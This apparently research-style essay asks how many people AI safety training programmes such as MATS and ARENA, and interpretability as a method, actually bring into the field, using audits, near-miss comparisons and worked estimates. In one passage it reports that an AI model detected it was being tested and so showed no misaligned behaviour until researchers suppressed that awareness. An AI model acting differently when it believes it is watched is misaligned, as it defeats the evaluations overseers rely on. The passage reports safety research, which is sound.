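The other organisation is AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in small teams. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb surveyed participants, traced what they did afterwards, and looked for people whose involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp. Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field. It also cautioned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those whose involvement rose sharply may not have needed the camp.

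BlueDot's 6% falls within Arb's range, but that doesn't make either figure reliable. Both depend on judging what each person would probably have done without the programme, and neither organisation followed similar people who had not taken part. Applying these percentages to MATS or ARENA would be little better than guessing, because those programmes choose people who are further along.

### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

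In 2026, Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to find and extract their published claims, then checked every figure against the programmes' own pages. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

| What the programme had published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
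| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its main figure | 2 |

All the programmes that discussed what participants would otherwise have done relied on the participants' own answers. Chris Clay, who assembled data on more than 600 fellowship alumni for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, called counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and asked for someone to find out what share of people would have entered the field without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters later found no sign that anyone had done so.

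Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that it mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He said it doesn't aim to be the only reason anyone gets a job, although it was for many of its alumni. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. He thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

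Helping people enter the field sooner is a sensible aim for a programme whose director expects very capable AI within a few years. But defending the programme this way concedes most of the claim that it brought in new people. Thomas-Walters pointed out that this acceleration can also be measured. MATS could compare how long its fellows and its rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

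The unpublished analyses may be better than anything public. But they were made to help a funder choose among grants, and a funder can reasonably back a programme for its research or its network without knowing how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Outsiders cannot check whether the analyses include a comparison group until Coefficient Giving publishes them.

ML4Good, the bootcamp organisation whose students Segerie taught, was not in the audit, but it published an impact assessment in response. It chose its outcome measures before surveying its alumni. It reported the response rate, its full costs and the main caveats, and tried to account for people who hadn't replied. Like the 17 programmes, it had no comparison group, but it intends to include one for its next cohort.

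### People on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposed a near-miss comparison using records that the programmes already hold. The programmes score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Statisticians call the formal version a regression discontinuity design. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used it in 2018 to study early-career research grants, which also go to the highest-scoring applicants.

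1. Choose the outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. The programme should publish this definition before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

2. Find the line. Each MATS stream ranks its own applicants, so MATS has dozens of lines. If Ruth was the last person to receive an offer from a control stream, the person to compare her with is the next one on that stream's list.

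3. Select applicants from a narrow band on each side, and check that the two groups were alike when they applied. They should have similar qualifications, similar references and about the same previous involvement in AI safety.

4. Find out what everyone is doing now. Public profiles, staff pages and conference papers will often be enough, which matters because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey. The person recording the outcomes should not know who got in. The programme also needs fresh consent or another legal basis, since applicants supplied their data for a different purpose.

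5. Subtract. If 60 of the 100 people just above the line work in AI safety and 45 of the 100 just below it do, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

In this invented example, a programme that looked only at its own alumni would report a 60% success rate. The comparison suggests that 45 of the 60 would have entered the field anyway.

A better application may still help someone find a job, even within the narrow band. Researchers allow for this by fitting an equation such as

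Yᵢ = α + β(Sᵢ − c) + τDᵢ + εᵢ

Y is 1 if person i works in AI safety and 0 otherwise, S is the person's application score, and c is the cutoff score. D is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for those below it. The β term accounts for any gradual rise in AI safety employment with the score, and ε is everything else that affects employment. The estimate of the programme's effect is τ, the jump in employment at the cutoff.

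The first admission decision doesn't fully determine who takes part. ARENA accepted 33 people for version 5.0, but five of them couldn't attend, and rejected applicants often try again, as many did at MATS. Suppose 95% of applicants above the admission cutoff take part and 30% of those below it get in later. The first decision then changes participation by only 65 percentage points, so a 10-point difference in outcomes between the two groups would mean an effect of about 15 points (10 ÷ 0.65) on the people whose participation depended on that decision.

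Other rejected applicants join a different programme. In Clay's data, 13 people had done both MATS and SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, and seven had done both MATS and ARENA. A near-miss comparison at MATS would therefore measure the effect of MATS relative to whatever its rejected applicants do instead. That difference could be close to zero even if the programmes together recruit many people.

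### Why noisy selection helps

If application scores measured promise perfectly, only applicants with almost the same score would be comparable. The more the scores depend on chance, the wider the range of scores over which applicants are nearly alike, and the more applicants a researcher can compare.

Selection from applications seems to involve a lot of chance. MATS tested how well information from applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. It explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. Scores on a programming test that had helped decide who got in had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. MATS concluded that this kind of selection is "fundamentally noisy".

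Thomas-Walters cites similar evidence from outside MATS. LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety, collected a senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had initially rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

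The MATS figures probably exaggerate the noise in selection, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and a score predicts less within a group already selected on it. Mentors were also rating research ability, and selection could be nearly random with respect to ability while still favouring people who would have entered the field anyway. For example, mentors were unusually likely to rank applicants with referees at AI safety organisations, and those applicants already had contacts who could help them find work. The two groups therefore need to be compared on earlier involvement as well as skill.

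The choice of cutoff matters too. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on waiting lists, who would make a good comparison group. MATS also used a single central score to decide who could apply to streams, and about 600 people passed. Mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600, so hardly anybody just above that cutoff became a fellow. A comparison there would show almost nothing about the effect of MATS, although it looks more convenient.

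### Why the programmes would have to pool their data

The main obstacle is the small number of applicants. In the invented example, with 100 applicants on each side, the estimate was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29. The programme might have made almost no difference, or it might account for nearly half of the 60 people who entered the field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points, researchers would need about 170 applicants on each side, and more once they fit the full equation.

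An ARENA cohort has about 30 people, and LASR Labs, another London programme, takes 12 to 16. If each cohort supplied ten people on each side of the line, researchers would need 17 cohorts. Widening the band would reduce that number, but the people being compared would be less alike. Several programmes would probably have to combine their records.

If the programmes combined their records, researchers could see when someone whom MATS rejected went to ARENA instead, and could begin to estimate the effect of attending any programme at all. That estimate would be an average across the programmes, so a funder couldn't use it to tell which of them worked. The programmes would have to match people across their records and agree on what counts as working in AI safety. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a consent-based database of participants and job applicants that could make this easier.

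A lottery among the strongest applicants would give a clearer answer. One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS try this for a single round, but Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. He thinks the field has too little time to risk even a slightly weaker cohort. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a comparison that uses past decisions, which, as Thomas-Walters replied, would not require any mentor to take a fellow they hadn't chosen.

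### A small trial of the idea

Future Academy, a related programme, was a free six-month course for students and people early in their careers, mostly new to effective altruism. It ended in April 2023. In Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organisers made a simple comparison between their fellows and the top 30 rejected applicants who weren't already heavily involved. They offered each of the 30 a $20 gift card to answer a survey, and 14 did.

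Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their career plans in a way that would do more good, but so did 71% of the rejected applicants. The difference is 21 percentage points, and both groups were so small that chance could explain much of it. Without the rejected applicants for comparison, the organisers could have credited the programme with nearly all of the fellows' changes.

The organisers also scored everyone's career prospects and reported that the rejected group scored about 40% lower. Their total for the fellows covers 25 people, apparently including four who had dropped out, but they scaled the rejected group's total up to only 21 people. Per person, the gap is about a third. If one more of the 14 rejected applicants had scored 10, the highest score anyone received, the gap would have shrunk to about 13%. Impact Academy acknowledged that its staff were biased judges and that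 it hadn't assigned people to the groups at random. The 16 people who didn't reply might also have changed the result.

The trial does show that rejected applicants will answer a survey for a small payment, and how much people's plans can change in six months without the programme. Only four of the 14 had done anything similar to Future Academy in the meantime.

### The strongest applicants

Several people objected that a near-miss comparison would leave out the participants who matter most. One, who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes, thinks the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. These top participants are never near the admissions cutoff, so the comparison could find no effect even if the programme had transformed their careers.

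Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help. They may do the most good, but the programme may make more difference to those who only just got in. She accepted that the estimate applies only to people near the admission cutoff. The estimate would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

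Her answer works better for whether people enter the field than for what they do afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He was already doing AI safety research with a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023, so the programme didn't recruit him. But he then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and he says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If he is right, his case may be one of the best arguments for funding MATS, even though it doesn't add to the number of people the programme brought into AI safety.

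## How much of the effect belongs to the method?

Suppose a near-miss comparison showed that a programme brings 12 people a year into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out. Defenders of interpretability couldn't credit it with all 12, or even with the ones who had worked on it, because without interpretability the programme could have taught the same people evaluations or AI control.

Researchers need four numbers to separate the two effects, but they only ever see one. In this invented example, each number is how many people enter AI safety in a year.

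| | With interpretability | Without interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 20 | 17 |
| Without the programme | 8 | 6 |

The programme effect is 20 − 8 = 12, and the method effect is 20 − 17 = 3. Removing both would leave the field with 14 fewer people, not 15, because one person needed both and is counted in both effects. If ten of the 20 had done interpretability projects, someone who counted projects would credit the method with ten people, more than three times the true figure.

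We can't get the 17 from a near-miss comparison, because nobody can run the same cohort twice with different topics. MATS came closest when it cut interpretability's share of its places. It had no trouble filling the later cohorts with more fellows working on other topics, though they may not be the people interpretability mentors would have chosen. In a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's director, Kidd, described the mix as 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control.

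### Other reasons for the growth

In the example, six people enter the field without either the programme or the method. The real number of such people has probably risen a good deal since 2022, for reasons that have little to do with interpretability. Each possible cause of growth should produce a different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | The fastest growth in interpretability, and fewer applications to a programme that cuts its interpretability places |
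| Public attention after ChatGPT | Growth in all kinds of AI safety work, including policy, and especially in introductory courses |
| Funding | More jobs and training places in the areas that funders favour |
| Salaries | More applicants with well-paid alternatives, and more interest in skills that AI companies hire for |
| Shorter forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive | People leaving degrees and jobs early for work that could help within a few years |
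| Advertising and easier applications | More applications to the programmes that made these changes, but little growth elsewhere |

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year. The field was growing by about 25%, a figure he took from Stephen McAleese's count. Applications to BlueDot's introductory courses were growing by about 370%. Public attention would explain this pattern better than the popularity of one technical method, since people who have just become worried about AI are likely to start with an introduction.

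But Kidd said the probable reason was BlueDot's marketing, and MATS had begun to advertise more widely too. It had sponsored NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the podcast on which he was speaking. For summer 2026, MATS sent its call for applications to an academic mailing list for language researchers. In 2023, it had aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups because they had recently grown.

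Funding affects how many people can enter, regardless of how many apply. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the scholars its mentors wanted. It had lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and estimated that this made room for about 18 more people in a cohort of 63.

The stipend can't explain much of the later growth in applications, because it barely rose. It was $1,200 a week that winter, assuming a 40-hour week, and $1,250 a week for summer 2026 ($15,000 over 12 weeks). Pay after the programme is a more plausible attraction. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company would earn about $350,000 a year, and said that safety staff there earn as much as their colleagues.

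High salaries and short forecasts should both draw people out of academia. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2026. The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but it isn't comparable with the earlier ones because the education levels listed for that cohort add up to only 75%. MATS concluded that its applicants were becoming slightly less credentialed, but its figures contradict this for every cohort before the last.

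Kidd took 2033 as a central estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), with a 20% chance by 2028. Someone who believes this has a reason to apply now instead of finishing a long PhD, and to choose AI control, which is meant for systems that may arrive soon, over slow interpretability work that tries to reverse-engineer a whole model. Shorter forecasts could therefore increase the total number of newcomers while reducing interpretability's share.

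These causes can also bring people into the field through the method. News about ChatGPT may have made Ruth worry about AI, and the interpretability tutorial may have been the first thing she found to do about it.

### Five times as many applicants

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from MATS. It had 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 cohort, and after that cohort it announced a cut in mechanistic interpretability. For summer 2026 it had 2,210 applicants (2,203 after removing duplicates).

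| Cohort | Applications | Interpretability places (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 28 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 32 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 18 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 15 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 27 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | – |

Most of the figures for places are estimates, calculated by multiplying the size of the cohort by interpretability's share of its research or posters, so they may be off by several people. Even so, interpretability places fell by almost half between the first cohort and the summer of 2025, while applications more than tripled. If interpretability had been the main reason people applied to MATS, applications should have fallen or at least stopped growing. This is some evidence that most applicants wanted a way into AI safety more than a particular method.

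It is weak evidence, though, partly because the fivefold increase compares a winter cohort with a summer one. The two winter cohorts after 2023–24 each drew fewer applications than the preceding summer's cohort. Applications tripled between the winter of 2023–24 and the winter of 2026.

Applying also became easier. In 2023 Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a research problem, and another mentor asked them for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a kind of mathematical model. MATS admitted that its demanding process discouraged some promising people. For summer 2026, it shortened the main application, which took most people only one or two hours. People with only a slight interest in AI safety might be more willing to apply when it takes so little time.

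Applicants also had more to choose from. In the summer of 2024 MATS had 40 mentors, at least four of whom worked on governance. By 2026 it had separate tracks for policy, technical governance, theory and computing infrastructure. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants chose the track for experimental research, which includes most interpretability work. Without the other 520, applications would still have almost quadrupled.

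The cut was also a poor test of what applicants wanted. Because the programme grew, the first cohort after the announcement probably had slightly more interpretability places than the one before. By the time MATS explained its plans publicly, 1,331 people had already applied for that summer or the following winter, so the news can have influenced few of the summer's applicants. Every cohort also still included interpretability, so people interested only in that could always apply.

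Most importantly, no similar programme kept its interpretability share while everything else changed. Applications to MATS might have reached 3,000 if it had kept the old mix. The totals also can't show how many applicants to other streams first came to AI safety through interpretability.

The number of applications is also a poor measure of how many people enter. Applications grew fivefold while places roughly doubled, so the share of applicants who got in fell from 15% to less than 6%. If interpretability had drawn 300 more applicants in 2026, the cohort would still have had about 120 fellows.

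### A worked estimate

A rough calculation for winter 2023–24, when interpretability was most popular at MATS, shows how large the method's effect could have been there. Each step depends on an assumption.

1. Take the 63 scholars and multiply by 52%, the share of the cohort's talks that featured interpretability. This gives about 33 people. It assumes that talks and scholars divide in the same way. With MATS's other figure for that cohort, 44% of research, there would be 28.

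2. Multiply by 34%, the share of scholars who said that without MATS they would have spent the winter at a technology company outside alignment, or taking classes. This gives about 11. It assumes that the interpretability scholars answered like everyone else, that nobody chose both answers, and that none of the classes were a step towards alignment.

3. Halve the result, because some of the 11 would have entered AI safety later anyway. This leaves between five and six. The half is a guess with no data behind it.

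4. Multiply by m, the share of those five or six who came only because interpretability was on offer. Nobody knows m.

As a formula, the estimate is

63 × 0.52 × 0.34 × 0.5 × m ≈ 5.6m

| Share who came only for interpretability (m) | Counterfactual entrants |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 |
| 50% | about 3 |
| 90% | about 5 |

The guess in the third step affects the result almost as much as m does. If only a fifth of the 11 would have entered later anyway, the total before the last step is about nine people instead of five or six. If four-fifths would have, it is about two. Combining the extremes of this guess and m gives anything from a fifth of a person to eight people.

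The estimate may be too high because it assumes that MATS would have left the missing scholars' places empty. With 429 applicants, it would surely have filled them. The replacements would have been a little weaker on paper, but some would also have been new to alignment research. If they were as likely as the original scholars to be counterfactual entrants, interpretability would have changed who entered through that cohort but not how many, so the method effect on the cohort would be zero.

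The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only people whom interpretability drew in when they applied. About 37% of scholars said they would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, which would be about 12 of the 33. Some of them may have become interested in alignment through an interpretability tutorial two years earlier. If that were true of a quarter of them, and they would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the method would have brought in three more people. The estimate also leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of interpretability.

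Cutting the stipend by $10 an hour gave MATS 18 more places. On the same assumptions, those places would have brought in about three counterfactual entrants (18 × 0.34 × 0.5), about as many as interpretability did with m at 50%.

### Headcounts by research area

If interpretability had driven the growth of AI safety, interpretability should have grown faster than other areas. McAleese's 2025 count allows a rough check. He listed organisations, assigned each to one area, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. He estimated about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

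Some of the increase comes from organisations he had missed the first time. His fitted curves, which are a little safer to compare, show growth of about 21% a year in technical staff and 30% in non-technical staff. Interpretability tutorials are unlikely to have drawn people into non-technical jobs such as policy, so something else was bringing people into AI safety at least as quickly.

Adding up his entries by area gives the following totals.

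| Area | Organisations | Staff | Staff at organisations founded since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 65 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 82 | 20 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 1 |

Interpretability had about a fifth of the technical staff, and six of its ten organisations were founded in 2024, soon after sparse autoencoders became popular. But evaluations grew more, and public money and government concern explain that growth better than free notebooks do. All three evaluations organisations were founded in 2023, and half of their staff worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

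The categories are crude. McAleese put all 40 of the people he counted at Anthropic under interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind, which has a well-known interpretability team, under miscellaneous research. He worked mainly from public web pages, and several researchers told him he had missed academics or counted too few people at their organisations. He also assumed that every organisation had the same number of staff each year from its founding as it had in 2025, which makes the early totals too high and makes growth look too slow. A headcount, like a cohort's research mix, also doesn't show what first attracted anyone to the field.

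If the method brought in one to five people per MATS cohort who would not otherwise have entered the field, two cohorts a year would add two to ten people. The technical field grew by roughly 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025, so they would account for 2% to 10% of that growth if they all stayed. Tutorials, hackathons and other programmes could add to the method's total, but nobody has the figures to make a similar estimate for them.

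### Finding the missing share

MATS already holds records that bear on m. In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the stage of choosing particular streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts 604 applicants for interpretability and 699 for dangerous capabilities. These add up to 499 more than the 804 applicants, so at least 499 people (83% of the interpretability applicants) must have applied to both. Those people were therefore willing to be considered for a quite different kind of work.

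If m had been 17% in the winter of 2023–24, the worked estimate would come to about one person. But m could have been higher. Adding a second stream took little effort, and some applicants may have added evaluations as a backup even though they wouldn't have applied to a programme without interpretability. The figures also leave out Nanda's stream, where people who wanted only interpretability were most likely to apply.

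MATS could narrow the range by asking every interpretability applicant whether they would have applied to another stream if it had offered no interpretability that year. It should ask after people have submitted their applications and promise that mentors won't see the answers, because applicants who want a place have a reason to sound flexible. It should also ask what first interested them in AI safety, and when, to identify people whom the method had recruited years before.

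Applicants are a better group to survey than fellows because there are more of them. For a share near 50%, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points with answers from 33 fellows and about four with answers from 604 applicants. The applicants' average might not hold for the few who get in, but MATS could compare the two groups after making its offers.

People don't always know what they would have done, so MATS should check the answers against behaviour. It could see how many applicants who preferred interpretability accepted an offer when their only one came from another kind of stream. According to MATS, three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 selection, so it could also see how many of their applicants moved to other streams and how many gave up.

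An experiment with advertisements would provide stronger evidence still. MATS could write two versions of its call for applications, one opening with interpretability and the other with evaluations, and randomly choose which student groups and mailing lists receive each. The link MATS sent to the language researchers already carried a tag identifying the list, so MATS could use such tags to count the applications from each version. If both versions brought in similar numbers of newcomers to AI safety, interpretability would be doing little to attract them. The experiment would still miss anyone already drawn in by a tutorial, so MATS would also need the question about first interest.

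## Did the entrants stay, and did the field need them?

Suppose an interpretability tutorial did bring Ruth, the bank engineer, into AI safety in 2024. The field gained very little if she was back at the bank a year later, and it may have gained nothing if she stayed but took a job that someone equally good had also wanted. There is more evidence about whether people stayed than about whether the field needed them.

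### Who was still in the field

Of the 72 alumni who told MATS in its 2024 survey what they were doing, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, including most of those on safety teams at AI companies. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. The rest included a postdoc who studied something else and thought about alignment in their spare time.

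About 85 alumni (54%) didn't answer, so the share of all alumni still in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if all of those 85 had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. It is probably somewhat lower than the 78% of respondents who said they worked on alignment, since people who have moved on have less reason to answer.

The winter 2023–24 cohort is the most relevant because interpretability's share of MATS was at its largest then and sparse autoencoders were new. MATS followed up with the 36 scholars from that cohort who stayed for a four-month extension, which ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them replied. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. The full-time share of all 36 would be 31% if none of the non-respondents were working full-time on AI safety, and 81% if all of them were.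 These scholars were also a selected group, since they needed their mentor's endorsement and their own funding to get an extension.

Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were in PhD programmes. Some of the independent researchers were still looking for permanent jobs, so their research may have been temporary. Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. According to MATS's summary, 6% were at technical safety organisations, while the main text gives about 17% at established organisations. The larger figure is more plausible because it makes the categories add up to 18 people.

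ARENA's results are less useful on this point because they mostly describe people who have just finished the course. Of the 33 participants in its 2024 cohort, four moved straight into AI safety roles, 24 more were looking for such roles, and two decided against working in the field. Without a later follow-up, the results don't show how many of the 24 found one.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey had more replies, but they came mainly from engaged alumni, and the results are hard to use. The breakdown by cohort covers 106 people and, when totalled, puts 95% of them at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies. Some jobs could count as both, but the table also puts all 18 respondents from the newest extension at frontier companies, although that extension can hardly have ended by the time of the survey. MATS's written conclusion gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80%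 or more. Nearly a third of the 106 came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had barely had time to leave the field.

Chris Clay looked up the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, so his data don't depend on who answers a survey. His results suggest that around 80% stayed in AI safety, but he produced them quickly and didn't formally define what counted as working in the field. MATS gave the same figure for its own alumni when it invited applications for summer 2026.

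Most fellows therefore seem to stay for at least the first year or two. None of these sources compares interpretability researchers with other fellows, so people who came for a fashionable method may have left sooner or stayed longer than the rest.

### Leaving the method but not the field

Daniel Tan, who took up sparse autoencoders when they became popular and trained in Nanda's stream, gave up mechanistic interpretability around the end of 2024. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he explains that he wanted to know a model's goals and beliefs but had learned little about either from the method. He had looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests and found almost nothing of interest. After six months he concluded that models are messier inside than the available theories allow. He also blamed a lack of good mentorship, poor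 self-management and, above all, low motivation.

He moved to what he called prosaic interpretability, which uses experiments to establish general facts about language models without starting from a theory of their internals. One of his examples was the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements like "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Some readers objected that such work studies a model's inputs and outputs, and so is hardly interpretability. A count of interpretability researchers might therefore not show that he had left, depending on how it classified this work.

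In January 2025 Tan returned to MATS to work with Owain Evans, whose research he had admired. He co-wrote the 2025 paper that first reported emergent misalignment. Tan stayed in the field after he stopped working on sparse autoencoders, and his later work was at least as influential as his work on them.

It is less clear that his earlier training helped. In a comment on his own post, Tan doubted that mechanistic interpretability had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. He thought it had taught him to work fast, to get quickly to a graph and to be careful not to fool himself, though he stressed that this was one person's experience. Research on emergent misalignment depends on fine-tuning and evaluation, two of the skills he doubted he had learned much about. The research habits and the connections may have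 helped him most, and he could also have picked those up in another stream.

Nanda's own team made a similar move. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda recalled that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had learned little in the first half of that year. The researchers had been trying to make the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately, without knowing whether this made the autoencoders more useful. When they tried autoencoders on practical tasks, the technique was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When they already knew which concept they were looking for, probes and steering vectors worked better.

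Nanda argues that his colleagues' experience is still valuable after the change, because they know how to work with a model's internals and have learned how many false explanations can fit the same behaviour. His favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had detected that it was being tested. Researchers used a steering vector to suppress that awareness, and could then resume looking for misalignment. The method was much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, but it came from the same line of work.

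This is better evidence that an established team can redirect its skills than that a newcomer can. Nanda's colleagues had salaries and a manager who changed direction with them. Tan warned that sparse-autoencoder work done outside a large company would probably interest only other mechanistic interpretability researchers. Someone with a year of such work and no mentor would have more trouble getting hired by an evaluations team.

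Cody Rushing made the kind of move Segerie hoped for. After training with Nanda at MATS, he went to Redwood Research to work full-time on AI control. Nanda cited him on the 80,000 Hours podcast as an example of someone who had left interpretability for what was probably more useful work, and said he sometimes advised people to do the same.

### Jobs in ordinary machine learning

People can also use skills that outlast the method to leave the field. Some newcomers may choose interpretability partly because it gives them a well-paid alternative to safety research. A stronger version of this argument includes the claim that AI companies sponsor junior positions partly because some hires may end up improving the companies' products.

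Critics doubt the claim about companies because nobody has produced evidence that Google DeepMind supports Nanda's mentoring to recruit capabilities researchers, and companies have other reasons to fund safety teams. The claim about newcomers is more plausible, but interpretability may attract people who already like machine-learning engineering, in which case it didn't give them the alternative.

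If many people were leaving by this route, more should turn up in capabilities work. The 2024 survey found only one, but MATS later learned of two more who had finished the program in the same period and answered after the cutoff. Including them would make the share 3 of 74 (4.1%), but MATS objected that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also replied late. One of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on both pretraining and alignment there, and the third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety. Clay similarly estimates that about 30 people (4.5%) work at frontier companies outside their safety teams.

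The true figure could be higher, because people who have left for capabilities work may avoid alumni surveys. But Tan also felt he had missed much of the engineering that an ordinary job requires, which counts against the argument. Most scholars in the spring 2024 extension worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that leading companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Another alumnus, a former machine-learning engineer, thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Interpretability may help people get ordinary machine-learning jobs without being especially good training for them.

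### Two candidates for one post

Keeping a recruit adds to the field only if she does work that others wouldn't have done. Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 training programmes, counts a placement as growth only if the person wouldn't have entered the field anyway and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. None of the programmes had published anything about the second condition.

Suppose that Ruth would have stayed at the bank if she hadn't found the tutorial. Let R be the value of her work in her new post, F the value of the work the other finalist would have done there, and F′ the value of whatever he does for AI safety instead. The field's gain is

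R − F + F′

Suppose a recruit's work is worth 1, and the candidate who would otherwise have had the job would have done work worth 0.9. If that candidate leaves for advertising, the field gains only 0.1. If he finds other safety work worth 0.9, the field gains 1. But if he gets that work by displacing a third candidate, the third candidate's lost work must also be subtracted. The field gains a whole person only if someone along this chain fills a post that would have stayed empty or creates their own work.

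Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time staff in AI safety in 2025. If that number grew by 25% in a year, there would be about 275 new posts, roughly one for every seven to nine graduates.

This ratio is an overestimate because McAleese's count is incomplete, some fellows return to a degree or take a second fellowship, and departures open up existing posts. But even with three times as many openings, there would be two or three graduates for each.

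The people who could supervise them are scarcer. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them concerned with technical work. It concluded that organisations had too few senior researchers to train juniors, even where they had the money to hire them. The organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. Żurek also found a shortage of experienced operations staff and grantmakers, and interpretability tutorials are unlikely to train people for those roles.

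Automation may make junior researchers even less useful. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it. They expected demand to fall for junior technical work within two to five years, and to rise for people who can choose good research questions. Organisations still mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, but MATS thought that training people to set new agendas might be worth more to the field. If these views are right, the short, well-defined experiments that made interpretability easy to enter give newcomers practice at the part of research whose value is falling fastest. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, so they indicate what employers expect but don't measure vacancies.

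According to Żurek, several fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that suitable candidates are harder to find than applicants. A long list of applicants therefore doesn't prove that the second choice is nearly as good as the first. Fellowships also give employers months of evidence about a candidate, so even when an equally good person was available, a fellowship may have saved an employer the work of finding out who was good.

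Employers could answer the question more directly. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person they chose hadn't applied. She would also examine how long posts stay vacant and how often employers readvertise them. The closest evidence she found was a report by 80,000 Hours on 15 headhunted recruits, whose employers hadn't otherwise been considering them.

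### Too many people in interpretability

Displacement is probably most severe in the most crowded method. Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Nanda describes mechanistic interpretability as "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda put it more mildly in the interview, saying he expected interpretability to attract a disproportionate share of people because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone. It also had better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control. He thought too few people were excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, for example through scalable oversight. He said that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a less crowded area.

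He still wanted more good people in interpretability, partly because he thinks AI safety as a whole is too small a part of the AI field. He also thinks people in the field exaggerate how easily researchers can switch between methods. He believes he would be much less effective outside interpretability, because quick results motivate him and he finds its problems beautiful. In his experience, the best junior researchers are far better than the competent ones, and what makes them excellent may not transfer to another method.

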